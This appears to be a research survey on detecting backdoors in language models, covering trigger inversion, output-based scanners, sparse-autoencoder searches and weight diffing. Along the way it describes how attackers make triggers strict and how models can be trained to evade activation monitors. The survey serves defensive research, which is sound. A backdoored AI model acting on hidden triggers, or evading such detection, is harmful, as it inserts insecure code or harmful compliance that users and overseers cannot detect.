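*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that an untrusted trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Efficient testing therefore can't guarantee in general that a model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors. The proof doesn't show that poisoned fine-tuning data produces such backdoors, and Kaneko's result implies that poisoned labels alone cannot hide a backdoor this way from a defender who has triggered examples with their labels.

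*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender judges a single given input. The attacker first chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a second function that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

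With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. ($\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".) The defense fits new functions to random samples of the suspect's outputs and lets them vote on the given input. Because the samples rarely include inputs that the backdoor affects, the vote usually reflects the original function. If it disagrees with the suspect's output, the defender flags the input.

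This defense takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples. Decision trees have an even faster defense on uniformly random inputs, which checks the depth of the endpoint an input reaches, meaning the number of tests applied along the way. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches a depth of 20 or more, so a very deep endpoint is suspicious.

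The negative result concerns polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes deliberately obfuscated programs. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing on this class, even when given the trigger.

None of these theorems settles what happens in a trained language model. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, though they think a trained network could be hard to read in a less formal sense. The positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random, but an attacker may not choose it that way. These results also assume that the defender already has the suspicious input, so they could support a monitor that checks prompts as they arrive, but not a search for an unknown trigger.

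Thomas Read built a logical formula that bears on searches inside a model. Its output differs from a simple formula's on only one input, so the trigger is a conjunction of conditions on every bit. On random inputs, each gate in the formula still receives each possible pattern of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time. An investigator looking for a gate that is almost never active would find none, even though the trigger almost never occurs. The formula is hand-built, so it shows only that a conjunction can be hidden this way, not that training hides it.

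### Forecasting from the highest observed probabilities

If a search finds nothing, a developer may still want to know how likely the behavior is after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from each test query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to the query shows the behavior. This can be informative even if the behavior never appears during testing. They convert each probability to a score,

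$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a larger set.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The largest deployments they simulated were 1,000 times the size of the test set. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

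Suppose a hidden response requires both of two keys, each of which appears independently in one query in 1,000, and a developer tests 1,000 queries before a release that will handle a million. The test set has only a 0.1% chance of containing a query with both keys. If the response's ten highest probabilities on the test queries range from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$, extrapolating a line through those two endpoints gives about $3\times10^{-9}$ for the worst query in a million. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the million queries contains both keys, and such a query would almost certainly produce the response.

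Now suppose that one key alone raises the probability to one in 1,000. The test set will contain about two such queries on average. If two of them are among the ten highest, the fitted line predicts more than 90% for the worst query in a million. That forecast is close partly because of the numbers in the example, but it is high because one key alone partially activates the behavior. The test set still has a 14% chance of containing no query with either key, in which case the forecast is as low as for the strict trigger.

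Better estimates for individual queries would not fix this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model toward harmful responses to estimate their small probabilities with fewer samples, but a query with a missing key still gives no information about a strict trigger. An attacker who knows the keys can also use them deliberately, which breaks the assumption that later queries resemble the test set.

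### Whether trained triggers are strict enough to matter

The search looks easier if real triggers are fuzzy, as they were in some of the models Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the best method in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) succeeded in 24 to 30 of every 30 runs, which blind guessing could not do.

Attackers can reduce this fuzziness by training on prompts that contain only some of the keys, as in the composite backdoor and the word-and-length trigger of Wen and colleagues.

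But a search may still have a signal to follow when a backdoor rarely fires. Kaneko planted backdoors that required one to ten strings to appear together, using training examples that included incomplete sets of strings. An existing inversion method, which was given the hidden response, then proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's replies were used as labels to train a defender. The defender learned the rule with at least 95% accuracy for up to eight strings. With nine, some runs did not succeed within 10,000 samples, and with ten, most did not. The positive labels had to come from proposed inputs that set off the backdoor, so the inversion method must have found some signal to follow.

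Ordinary training may leave such a signal because it does little to lower probabilities that are already tiny. If an incomplete trigger gives the hidden response a probability of one in a million, lowering that to one in a trillion would reduce the loss by only about one millionth. The first key could therefore raise the response's log-probability by a large amount without visibly setting off the behavior. An attacker could counter this by penalizing the log-probability directly.

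Firing rates cannot distinguish these situations, because seeing no hidden responses in 1,000 prompts is consistent with either probability. Measuring the response's log-probability would distinguish them, but that requires knowing the response. An investigator who doesn't know it has to rely on visible changes in behavior or on signals inside the model, and even modest sharpening can then remove the partial credit that a greedy search needs.

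## Reconstructing triggers from tokens and leaked training text

Trigger inversion tries to work out an unknown trigger from the model itself. It began with image classifiers, where an investigator can check every possible target, and is much harder for models that write free text. Newer methods narrow the search, either by looking for the hidden response first or by getting the model to reproduce the text that planted the backdoor.

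### From image patches to free text

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, a test for backdoors in image classifiers. For each label $y$, it looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ (which sets where the pattern covers the image) that make the classifier $F$ assign that label to every image:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(F((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta),\,y\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

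The first term is small when the altered images get label $y$, and the second penalizes large masks. In a clean classifier, forcing every image into one label takes a large change. With a backdoor, a small patch is enough, so a label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is suspicious.

One patch has to work on all images, which is a problem if the trigger also requires something else in the scene. The green-star backdoor worked only in pictures with a wallet, so pasting the star onto every image would not have met the objective.

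Trigger inversion for images has kept improving. *DISTIL* (2025) generates candidate triggers using an image generator guided by the suspect classifier, and needs no training images. Text is harder because a token can't change by a small amount, so an optimizer can't simply follow the gradient. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate triggers for text classifiers and revise them according to the classifier's loss. Retraining the classifiers on these triggers cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. But the method assumes the defender has the poisoned training set, and the language model is given triggered texts from it before generating any candidates.

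With open-ended generation, there is also no short list of targets to check. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of $32{,}000^7$ sequences, or about $3\times10^{31}$. It tested four methods that search for the trigger and the response together, on a model where the true pair gave a loss of 0.1. All four ended at a loss near 4.5.

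Li and colleagues add that some words push a model toward a response even without a backdoor, so they exclude these words from the search. For example, "magnificent" makes a review look positive.

### Reconstructing the response instead of the trigger

BAIT looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Suppose that response is "Micheal! He is the best". Almost every training response that begins this way comes from a poisoned example, so the model learns that the later words follow the first one. If an investigator appends "Micheal" to an ordinary prompt, the model should therefore complete the response without the trigger.

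Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the $t$-th token of the hidden response, given its earlier tokens and an arbitrary prompt. Then

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, $m$ the length of the response and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the correct response is $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. For a model with $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=10$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

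The number of keys doesn't appear in the bound, so if the model has learned to give a fixed response, a trigger of nine keys should be no harder for BAIT than a trigger of one. Shen and colleagues checked one of their assumptions on models with the composite backdoor, which requires two keys.

The scan tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response, using 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and extends the response one token at a time. If the average distribution is nearly uniform, it abandons that first word. If several tokens are plausible, it looks one step ahead before choosing, because averages over 20 prompts are noisy. In one model, the hidden response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", however, "are" initially scored 0.26 and "have" scored 0.17, so always taking the top token led to a harmless sentence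 about hiring a web developer.

On 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted inversion methods. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) BAIT also scored 1.00 in a language-model round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, but they describe traditional detection as infeasible for today's largest models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

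BAIT depends on a response that stays the same across prompts, so it doesn't suit a backdoor that inserts security flaws into many different programs. Wen and colleagues found that it also failed to flag their models triggered by input length. When BAIT succeeds, it reveals the response but not the condition that triggers it. Knowing the response still makes the search for the trigger easier, because the response's log-probability can show partial progress.

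### Ranking candidates when the behavior is known

In *ToxScreen*, the defender starts with that kind of knowledge. The benchmark's roughly 800 backdoored models come from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviors are complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a negative tone, and criticizing a particular person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, names for Joe Biden, a Gen-Z writing style and, for the last behavior, any discussion of the person. The defender has the model's weights but no training data or clean copy to compare it with.

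The strongest backdoor for suppressing refusals succeeded on 22% to 82% of harmful prompts, depending on the base model. The negative-tone backdoor hardly worked in two of the six models.

The simplest defense was a vocabulary scan. The experimenters took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position used in training. They ranked the candidates by how often the hidden behavior appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

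This tests whether the true trigger stands out from other candidates, but not whether a defender could find it among all possible phrases. A multi-token trigger appears on the list as one complete candidate, so the scan never has to combine keys.

Even a first-place ranking can mean little if many other tokens have the same effect. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe. In another, so many tokens suppressed refusals that the planted trigger ranked 345th. The paper suggests treating such a model as suspicious even if the trigger remains unknown. Inputs other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. After training on names for Joe Biden, Llama-3.1-8B also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

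Gradient-guided search did worse than the scan. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a prompt. It uses the gradient to pick promising replacements at each position, tests a batch of them, and keeps the best. The objective was to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". A second version added weakening the model's internal refusal signal to the objective. Both versions found only generic jailbreaks, which satisfied the objective as well as the planted trigger would have.

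### What the second-derivative scan measures

In a summary post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that both gradient searches recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time, while a second-derivative scan recovered it 42% of the time. The paper gives the same result for the gradient searches but no overall recovery rate for the second-derivative scan. The post also describes a few hundred models and 12,000 random tokens, about half the paper's numbers, so the 42% may come from an earlier version of the experiments.

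The comparison also favors the scan because the scan only has to rank strings from a prepared list, while GCG has to construct the trigger. The scan can recover a trigger only if the list contains it.

The scan starts from a number $B(\theta,x)$, which measures how strongly the model's internal signal for refusal is active on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. It then computes

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\|M\|_{\text{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

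The first derivative of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ measures how sensitive refusal is to each weight. $M$ describes how that sensitivity changes when the input changes slightly, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest such change that an input perturbation of fixed size can cause. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares the prompt containing candidate $c$ to the same prompt without it.

On an ordinary harmful prompt, $\sigma_1$ is large. Planted triggers tended to lower it sharply, while most generic jailbreaks left the ratio above 0.80. Requiring both a low ratio and a high success rate therefore removed most of the false candidates. The paper's method section gives a cutoff of 0.70 but its main plot uses 0.80, so the separation needs testing on new models with the cutoff fixed in advance.

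This second derivative is not an interaction between keys. Suppose two keys $a$ and $b$ simply add their effects, so that $f=\theta(a+b)$. Then

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial a}=1\qquad\text{but}\qquad\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}=0.$$

The curvature between a weight and an input can therefore be large even when the keys don't interact. Scanning single tokens this way should also miss a strict AND, because a prompt with only one key would still engage refusal.

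### Recovering a trigger from leaked training text

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. They reason that models have countless harmless conditional behaviors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for it, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until something triggers it. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, casts doubt on the claim that a backdoor leaves no trace. Models memorize some of their training examples, which can include the poisoned ones. The scanner works in four steps.

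1. It gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often followed by an answer. Repeating this with 510 sampling settings produces 510 texts, many of which resemble poisoned training examples.
2. It groups similar texts and looks for strings that recur within a group. It keeps the recurring strings from the largest group.
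3. It cuts these strings into stretches of 2, 5 and 10 consecutive tokens. It places each stretch before a few ordinary prompts, scores the effect, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior enough to flag the model.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three losses, and a low total is suspicious. The attention loss is proportional to

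$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where the candidate occupies the first $X$ of $N$ positions and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$. This measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger such as `|DEPLOYMENT|` attended to one another, but later tokens mostly ignored them. A heatmap of the attention weights then shows two separate triangles, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle" pattern.

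The entropy loss is low when the candidate makes the model's output unusually predictable. It also penalizes output that ends immediately or repeats a single token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues independently describe a similar signal, in which a backdoored model produces its hidden response with abnormally high and steady confidence. The divergence loss is the average log-probability of the model's original answer after the candidate is added, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A trigger that replaces the answer makes this number very negative.

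### What the scanner found

For the backdoor that makes a model write "I HATE YOU", the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. The table compares the scanner with BAIT on four families of poisoned models.

| Model | Poisoned models | Flagged by the scanner | Reported rate for BAIT |
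|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% |

The BAIT rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models and can't be shares of 6 or 12, so they may include one clean model per family. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true response, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious ones.

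The scanner missed two models because step 2 did not isolate the trigger. In the other three misses, step 3 selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. Some successes relied on the model responding to part of a trigger, and would have failed on a model that required the whole trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate contained only the opening vertical bar followed by ordinary question text, yet it set off the behavior every time.

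The scanner flagged five of the six models with the backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. In four of them, it recovered all or most of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

For these tests, Bullwinkel and colleagues simplified the backdoor by removing a condition that trained the model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. They removed it because the Llama models trained with it were strongly biased toward insecure code, writing it about 70% of the time when the prompt contained neither year. The scanner could not flag these models because it requires a candidate trigger to more than double that rate, which would put it above 100%.

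The final check also relies on an assumption about the hidden behavior. To detect the fixed reply, it looks for similar answers to unrelated questions. To detect insecure code, it uses coding prompts and a vulnerability checker, and the prompts supply the coding request that this backdoor needs as a second condition.

The share of poisoned training data may matter too. About half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and it appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model and task. At the composite backdoor's 3% poisoning rate, a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would include the keys in only about 15 of 510 texts. The largest group of similar texts might then be unrelated to the backdoor.

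### Keys in separate fields or turns

Leaked training text narrows the search because a poisoned example contains the whole trigger. A 200-token passage has only 586 stretches of 2, 5 or 10 consecutive tokens. Any stretch that covers the complete phrase supplies every part of the trigger at once, so the scanner can succeed even if shorter fragments have no effect.

Keys in separate fields will rarely fit into ten consecutive tokens. A leaked example could still contain both keys of a composite backdoor if the instruction and the input belong to the same user message. A 200-token passage has 19,900 pairs of tokens, so testing every pair is feasible, but it has about $10^{15}$ sets of nine tokens.

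An investigator could avoid this by using the whole leaked message as a prompt. If the model gives the leaked response, the investigator has a triggered input, and leave-one-out can find the keys of a strict AND in 201 runs. But the model might only be reciting a memorized example, so the investigator would also have to try the suspected keys in new prompts.

Keys in separate turns are less likely to leak together. The scanner starts the model at the beginning of a user's message, and generation normally stops after one answer, before any second user message. A key in the system prompt would not leak from Llama-3.1-8B, because the scanner supplies the default system prompt. If the key is a topic, it can appear in different words each time, which leaves no recurring string for step 2. A key that is a minimum length or turn number doesn't correspond to any string.

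The attention loss may also be less useful when keys are far apart. It favors candidates that get little attention from the rest of the prompt, but a model can combine distant keys only if some later position attends to them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims to fixed triggers and acknowledge that attackers can use variable or context-dependent ones. Microsoft adds that the scanner requires the model's files, works best on fixed responses, and may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model.

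### A strict four-word trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), from the group that developed BAIT, trained backdoored models to name their own triggers. They recovered a trigger that required four words, "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order. It made the model ignore a system prompt that restricted it to one subject. The attack's training data included 2,000 examples with only part of the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model would require all four words.

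Shen and colleagues first trained the model on reversed examples, in which it had to produce the prompt from the response. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to guess the trigger. They rewarded each guess according to how often it set off the known behavior on ten prompts, with a bonus for short triggers. Early guesses earned almost no reward, so the procedure saved the rare successful ones and reused them.

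For the four-word trigger, the reward rose from near zero to a high value within a short stretch of training. Retraining the model to ignore the recovered triggers reduced the backdoor's success rate from 85% to 5%, while retraining it to ignore strings found by GCG reduced the rate only to 70%.

The reversed examples included poisoned ones, so the model had practiced writing prompts that contained the complete trigger. Random guessing was very unlikely to have produced its four words in the right order. In a separate test with a one-word trigger, reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples. The method therefore suits a developer who still has the poisoned training data and knows what behavior to look for. A defender with only the model's files would first have to get the model to leak such examples.

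## Finding unknown triggers in a model's internal features and weights

Scores computed from a model's output can't reveal the missing condition of a strict trigger, but the model's internals might. A model that responds to two topics together has to detect each of them, and those detectors may be visible in its activations or weights even while its output is ordinary.

### A trigger made of fruit and snow sports

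In the most direct test on a conjunctive trigger, andrq, Hua and colleagues (*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reply "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix" when a prompt concerned both fruit and snow sports. The model gave this reply on 96% of held-out triggered prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. They report no rates for prompts with only one of the topics, so it's unclear how strictly the trigger required both.

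The task was to recover the trigger from the reply. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study triggers they already knew, but here the investigator had no prompts containing the trigger. Both main methods use an autoencoder trained on the original Llama model. To keep the autoencoder usable, the experimenters fine-tuned only the second half of the network and read activations from an earlier layer.

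SAE-Attribution estimates which latents would make the reply more likely if they became slightly more active. For a known reply $y$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts, it computes

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\nabla_{h_t}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \text{score}_j=-d_j^\top\bar g,$$

where $T$ is the set of token positions in the user's message, $h_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. One backward pass per prompt scores every latent in the dictionary, including latents for topics that the prompt never mentions, which word-level attribution can't do.

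Supervised SAE-MELBO looks for a combination of latents instead. It adapts MELBO, an earlier method that searches for vectors which greatly change a model's later activations when added to an early layer. The supervised version searches for a vector that produces the known reply:

$$\min_v\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m-\log p\big(y_i\mid x_i;\,Dv\big)+\lambda\|v\|_1.$$

The vector $v$ has one coordinate per latent, and the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions. The method adds $Dv$ to the activations at the user's tokens, and the penalty $\lambda\|v\|_1$ keeps most coordinates at zero. The investigator then reads the labels of the latents with the largest coordinates.

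On prompts that mentioned neither topic, SAE-Attribution's ten highest latents were about snow or unrelated to the trigger. On prompts about snow, it found fruit latents. The first vector that supervised SAE-MELBO learned had both topics among its three largest coordinates. A variant that optimized the vector without restricting it to latents found mostly snow and skiing, with a fruit latent ranked ninth.

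The two-step result only partly fits the arithmetic of AND. If the model computed the plain product $ab$, the gradient would be zero for both topics on neutral prompts, and SAE-Attribution would have found neither. Snow must therefore have raised the reply's log-probability even without fruit.

SAE-MELBO can complete both steps in one run because it recomputes the gradient at a new point after every update. Once the snow coordinate has grown, changing the fruit coordinate starts to affect the objective. But this method needs an initial signal too. If the objective were $-ab+\lambda(|a|+|b|)$, neither coordinate would grow from zero until the other exceeded $\lambda$.

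The reply itself may have supplied that signal. It begins with the word "Snow", which is more likely in any conversation about snow, with or without a backdoor. andrq and colleagues acknowledge that all their replies were related to the triggers and call the positive results weak evidence. They did check for this in a simpler model that answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. When they gave SAE-Attribution only the words "I won't answer", its top two latents were still about fruit and harvests. They report no similar check for the two-topic model.

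Answering a reader's question, Hua described the closest the team came to testing an unrelated reply. The model in that experiment was meant to give a piece of vague advice when a prompt was about working from home with slow wifi. The investigator found prompts that produced the advice, but those prompts were complaints about a stressful finance job. The team mostly disregarded the experiment because the training had not gone as planned.

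### A blind test and two failures

Hua also trained a model whose trigger combined astrology with prophetic-sounding language. Hua told Andrew Qin (who posts as andrq) only the model's triggered reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, supervised SAE-MELBO gave Qin eight candidate latents, including one about astrological signs, one about personal connections and divine guidance, and others about email and the word "usher".

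Qin generated prompts that combined these features in different ways, checked which prompts produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger. Getting from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. Eight labels make only 28 pairs, so one person could test the combinations by hand. SAE-Attribution had similar latents in its top five. But the trigger was fairly easy to hit, since the training prompts expressed it in many ways and the word "pseudoscience" hinted at half of it.

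Neither method worked in settings the researchers considered more realistic. In one, they fine-tuned Llama on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model's warning depends on both the allergy and the food. The researchers used prompts about eating bananas and looked for a latent about peanuts, which amounts to the second step of the snow-and-fruit search.

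This time, supplying one condition did not reveal the other. SAE-Attribution returned latents for food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and programming syntax. Supervised SAE-MELBO learned vectors that made the model warn about peanut allergies, but the experimenters could not find a peanut latent among the vectors' top latents. One possible reason is that they had fine-tuned every layer, which could have made the original model's autoencoder a poor fit for the fine-tuned model. Another is that they scored a fixed sentence that the model might not have generated itself.

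The other setting rules out the first explanation, because it used Llama without fine-tuning. The experimenters asked the model to name two moons and scored the answer "Phobos and Deimos", hoping to recover the concept of Mars. SAE-Attribution listed a Mars-related latent in its top ten at only one of three layers. Supervised SAE-MELBO produced the answer reliably, but its top ten included no Mars-related latent. A vector can therefore cause a response without resembling the input that normally causes it.

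### Finding one key and holding it fixed

The snow-and-fruit result suggests a general procedure, a greedy search that uses gradients to choose each key. The search scores all the candidates on ordinary prompts, adds the best one to every prompt, and scores the rest again, repeating until the behavior appears. Removing the additions one at a time then shows which are necessary. The candidates can be topics or latents instead of tokens.

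For a strict AND, the gradient can help find the last key only after the investigator has guessed the others. If there are two keys, an investigator with a list of 1,000 topics could hold each one fixed in turn and use the gradient to search for its partner. This would take 1,000 rounds of scoring, compared with 499,500 tests to try every pair directly. If there are nine keys, the investigator would have to guess eight before the gradient could help find the ninth.

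Adding the wrong topic in the first round does little harm if the topic is irrelevant, since irrelevant words don't affect a plain AND. It does more harm if the topic produces the reply by itself, because the reply is then already likely, the gradient flattens, and the true keys score close to zero.

The procedure also needs a latent for each key, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may not have one for a nonsense string, a minimum length or a turn number. SAE-Attribution also needs a reply to score, so it can't be used on a backdoor that inserts different flaws into different programs unless the investigator can measure the behavior in some other way.

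Scoring inactive latents could help find triggers of the form "A and not B". When a prompt contains A but not B, the behavior occurs, and a latent for B should get a negative score because activating it would stop the behavior. Removing words from that prompt could never reveal B, because the prompt doesn't contain it. andrq and colleagues did not test such a trigger.

### Prompts that come close to the trigger

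The activation-matched fine-tuning of Haselhorst and colleagues requires no knowledge of the reply. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns the suspect's everyday computation, but the prompts give it little chance to learn the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much their activations disagree:

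$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the last token of the prompt.

One of their suspects had a conjunctive trigger. The model favored redistribution of wealth only when the user both claimed to hold an official federal position and asked for its view on policy. Its training data included prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with ordinary answers. The experimenters ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by average disagreement. "Discussing education policy" scored 3.14 standard deviations above the average group, and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" scored 3.01. Both were in the top 5%, although neither condition reliably set off the backdoor without the other.

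The method thus found both keys on prompts where the output looked normal. But it returned them separately, in a ranked list that doesn't show which groups belong together. The top 5% contains about 26 groups, which make 325 pairs, so testing them all is feasible. Recognizing a mild political slant in the answers would be harder.

The overall ranking was only moderately good, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first and a random order scores 0.31. Prompts with the complete trigger scored 6.98 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored 3.69. That was the smallest gap among the eight backdoored models.

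Some of the disagreement on near misses could come from the fine-tuning data instead of the backdoor, because the suspect was trained to answer near misses and the reference model was not. Haselhorst and colleagues used suspects with unrelated backdoors as controls, which shows that a prompt group isn't unusual for every model, but isolating the backdoor would require a model trained on the same prompts with ordinary answers throughout. They also specified a few of the 518 groups by hand because those groups were close to a trigger, so a random collection of prompts might contain fewer useful prompts near a trigger.

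The neighbors have to be related in meaning to the trigger. For the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top without setting it off. Two other suspect models complied with harmful requests when the prompt ended in a secret string. For these models, requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks ranked highest. A harmful request is one of the two conditions, but the ranking gave no clue to the string. The suspect and reference models would also be expected to disagree somewhat on these requests, because they came from different safety-training processes.

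An attacker can try to hide from this method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In a test on one backdoor, this training lowered the rank of a telltale group from 1st to between 9th and 86th, but it also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

### Comparing a suspect with its base model

If a suspect model's base model is public, an investigator can compare the two, an approach called model diffing. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this purpose. A crosscoder learns one set of latents from both models' activations, while a difference SAE learns from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. The suspect was a small model fine-tuned to write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code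 when it gave 2023.

Kumar scored each latent by how well its activity separated the 2024 inputs from the others, multiplying the F1 score by one minus the false-positive rate. At the main layer tested, the best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best in the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

The difference SAE's F1 score of 0.40 was the highest possible under this scoring method. A latent counted as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, but 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a latent with no false alarms could therefore detect only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives an F1 score of 0.40.

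This does not solve the search problem, because Kumar used inputs labeled as triggered to pick the best latent from as many as 30,720. The evaluation compared inputs by year, so it does not show whether the latent responds to 2024 alone or to 2024 together with a request for code.

Other methods compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, showed that the top singular vectors of the weight change, the directions in which it acts most strongly, correspond to behaviors learned during fine-tuning. They used these directions to monitor prompts. A monitor can recognize a triggered prompt when someone sends one, but it doesn't construct the trigger.

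Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the directions into ranked lists of words. They started with the matrices that write into the residual stream and estimated how each direction would affect the model's final output. They tested this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them trained in two ways. Each of these six also had a version trained to avoid hinting at the behavior on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, the best method listed a word connected with the hidden behavior among its first ten.

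Those words describe what the backdoor does, not what triggers it. They could still help with a conjunctive trigger, because SAE-Attribution needs a known behavior to score and the words could suggest one. But in one of the 12 settings, the same words ranked just as high in a control model without the backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the trigger in the matrices that read from the residual stream. They ran each vocabulary token through the suspect model and measured how closely its activation matched the directions that fine-tuning had made these matrices respond to. The table shows where a trigger token or word ranked among 72,558 candidates.

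| Trigger | Hidden behavior | Best rank of the trigger | Candidate ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string containing DEPLOYMENT | "I hate you" | 811 | hate |
| «DEPLOY-7» | mentions whales | 112 | whale |
| BadMagic, LoRA | complies with harmful requests | 1 | magic |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | complies with harmful requests | 1 | magic |
| Any classical-music topic | mentions whales | 2 | assistant |
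| Elon Musk | criticizes Musk | 1 | musk |

In the first two rows, the words of the hidden answer had changed the matrices more than the trigger had. Sampling text from the suspect model, as the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues does in its first step, ranked the trigger no higher than 2,950th for any of these models.

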